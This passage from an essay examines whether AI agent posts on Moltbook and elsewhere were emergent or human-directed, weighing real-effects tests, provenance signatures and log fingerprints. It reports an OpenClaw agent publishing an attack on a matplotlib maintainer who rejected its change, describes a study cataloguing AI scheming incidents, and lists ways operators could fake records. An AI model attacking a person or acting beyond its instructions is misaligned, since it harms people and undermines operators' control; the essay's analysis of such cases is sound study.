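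It is harder to say how far researchers should avoid words like "wants" and "pretends". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor playing a gangster, whose own beliefs we can't infer from the role. But on Moltbook the character writes the posts, and may also read the operator's email. If Pincer's SOUL.md described an agent that longs to be free, "Pincer wants to be free" might predict its behavior quite well. "Wants" would then be a fair description of the character, as long as nobody took it to mean that the character had arisen by itself.

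Summerfield and colleagues concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because chimpanzees were not getting better at language every few months. A careful negative result about the agents of February 2026 might not hold for those of December.

### Real causes and real effects

Alexander's test for what was real on Moltbook, which began with whether a post had real causes, also asks whether it had real effects.

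The agent in his example complained about its work on a cryptocurrency site. The evidence that it was really annoyed would be stronger if it complained more when the work went badly. Suppose its operator then told it to make money and let it choose between another cryptocurrency site and an online shop. If its earlier frustration made it more likely to choose the shop, "annoyed" would be a reasonable description, whether or not it felt anything.

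As an example of a real effect, he imagines a religion among agents that forbids them to use tools on the Sabbath. If programmers then found that their assistants stopped working one day a week, the religion would matter outside Moltbook. He compares this to a man at a Renaissance fair who plays a barbarian so faithfully that he raises a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor. At some point it no longer helps to say that the man is only playing.

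This is a good answer to people who dismissed everything on Moltbook as role-play, since an agent that deletes files while playing a villain has still deleted them. But it requires checking. Alexander first took one agent's thanks for a new workflow as a promising example of a real effect, then noticed that the agent claimed to have spent "weeks" debating software designs, which no AI could have done.

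The test is much less useful for finding out where an idea came from, because a post that a person ordered can have real effects too. If Dana told Pincer to proclaim a Sabbath and stop work every Saturday, her projects would stall on those days. Shellraiser's campaign to be king of Moltbook, which was probably a person's work, is an actual example. Alexander thought it revealed nothing about AI behavior, but a token traded on the agent's name, so judged by its effects the campaign was among the most real things on the site.

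Someone deciding whether to disconnect an agent should mostly care about effects, but a claim of emergent behavior also needs the instructions.

### A better-documented case

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. This did not happen on Moltbook, but outsiders know much more about how the post came about than about how any of the famous Moltbook threads did.

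Shambaugh's Shamblog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the agent's SOUL.md and a statement from its anonymous operator. The operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work, and had otherwise sent only short replies, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the hit piece or reading it before the agent published it. SOUL.md describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes the instruction "Don't stand down", but it contains no instruction to attack anyone.

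GitHub, the site that hosts the code, also has a public record of 59 hours of continuous activity, during which the proposed change, the attack and a later apology all appeared. Shambaugh thought the agent had researched and written its long posts too quickly for a person to have done it by hand. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent.

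Those odds seem reasonable, although the evidence on instructions is weaker than it looks. The agent's published copy of SOUL.md matches the operator's, apart from some missing lines at the end, but the operator controlled the agent and could have supplied both. Nobody has published the model's logs or the messages from those 59 hours. Shambaugh also left open whether the operator or the agent wrote the combative lines, since agents are invited to edit the stock file. Even if the whole statement is true, the instruction to push back explains part of what the agent did, and the unrequested part would be its choice to attack a named person.

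Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) were less cautious in *Scheming in the wild*. They searched X for reports of AI systems misbehaving and collected 3.39 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. One language model narrowed these to 183,420, another scored those for evidence of scheming, and 698 separate incidents remained. The attack on Shambaugh got the highest score, 8 out of 9. To explain why it was so concerning, they wrote that the operator's file revealed that the agent was not explicitly designed to behave this way. But the file is an anonymous person's account of their own instructions, which is weaker evidence than a log would be.

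### What platforms could record

A platform could ask for more than a post's text and an account's key, starting with a signature from the company that runs the model.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. When Pincer's model wrote its sentence about the sleeping human, the company could sign the words together with the model's name and the time. OpenClaw would send the signature with the post, and Moltbook would display a mark if the signature matched the post. Changing one word would break the match, so readers who saw the mark would know that a model had produced exactly this text.

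They would not know from the company's signature why the model produced the text. Dana could write a manifesto herself and tell the model to repeat it word for word, and the company would still sign the result. Moltbook's reverse CAPTCHA had much the same weakness. The record therefore has to include the model's inputs: its files, the feed it read and any messages from its operator.

Publishing all of that would be a terrible idea, because a personal assistant's context can contain email, medical appointments and passwords. Storing it privately on the platform is not much better, as Moltbook's open database showed.

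It would be safer to publish only a fingerprint of each log, a short code calculated from its contents. Nobody could reconstruct the log from the fingerprint. But if people later disputed the post, Dana could give the log to a researcher, who would recalculate the code and confirm that she had not changed the log since publishing the fingerprint. If each file had its own fingerprint, she could reveal SOUL.md without revealing her email.

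There would still be ways around this:

- Dana could falsify the log before taking its fingerprint. The model company could prevent this by signing a fingerprint of the input it actually received, but many people run open models on their own computers, with no company involved.
- She could run the same heartbeat 50 times and publish only the most alarming result. The log of that session would be genuine, and it would contain no request for anything alarming. To catch this, the record would have to include the 49 posts she threw away.
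- She could put the idea in a post from another account and wait for Pincer to read it. The log would contain the post, but not the fact that Dana wrote it.

Sharing logs would also have to be voluntary in practice. An operator who had staged a post would decline to share the log, but so would many people who valued their privacy, so a refusal would not prove that the post was staged.

A rough version of such a record already exists for chatbots. Some companies let users share a link to a conversation, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider these links highly reliable because the user can't doctor the transcript. A link may still leave out standing instructions that the user set elsewhere. Agents mostly work outside chat windows, so reports about them tend to come as screenshots. To filter out fake screenshots, the researchers relied largely on a language model's judgment of whether a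 post looked plausible, but a competent forger would try to make a fake look plausible. They acknowledge that some fakes may remain and suggest contacting the people behind the reports when more certainty is needed.

### The same questions for debunkings

The gaps in the table are enough to support the modest claim that nobody has shown a post was emergent. Saying that a person wrote the post requires a log or a corroborated confession, because it is a claim about what composed the words. Business Today had neither for the thread Karpathy shared. The operator's app showed who stood to gain, and people treated it as if it also showed who wrote the text.

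Outsiders could at least check Harlan Stewart's report of a missing post, ideally by running a second search in an independent archive covering that day.

Claims about the whole site, including claims of widespread rebellion, need a random sample of posts. Tracing the famous screenshots can't provide one, because people chose those posts for being startling. The ratio of 88 agents to each owner can't replace a sample either, because it doesn't count posts. If agents only write what people tell them to, the behavior should disappear in a controlled run with neutral instructions, which researchers could test.

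Numbers from debunkings also change as people repeat them. While considering whether a person had only pretended to be MJ Rathbun, Shambaugh cited an estimate that 54% of Moltbook's activity came from humans posing as bots. Li's 54% was a share of accounts, not of activity, and it measured only irregular timing.
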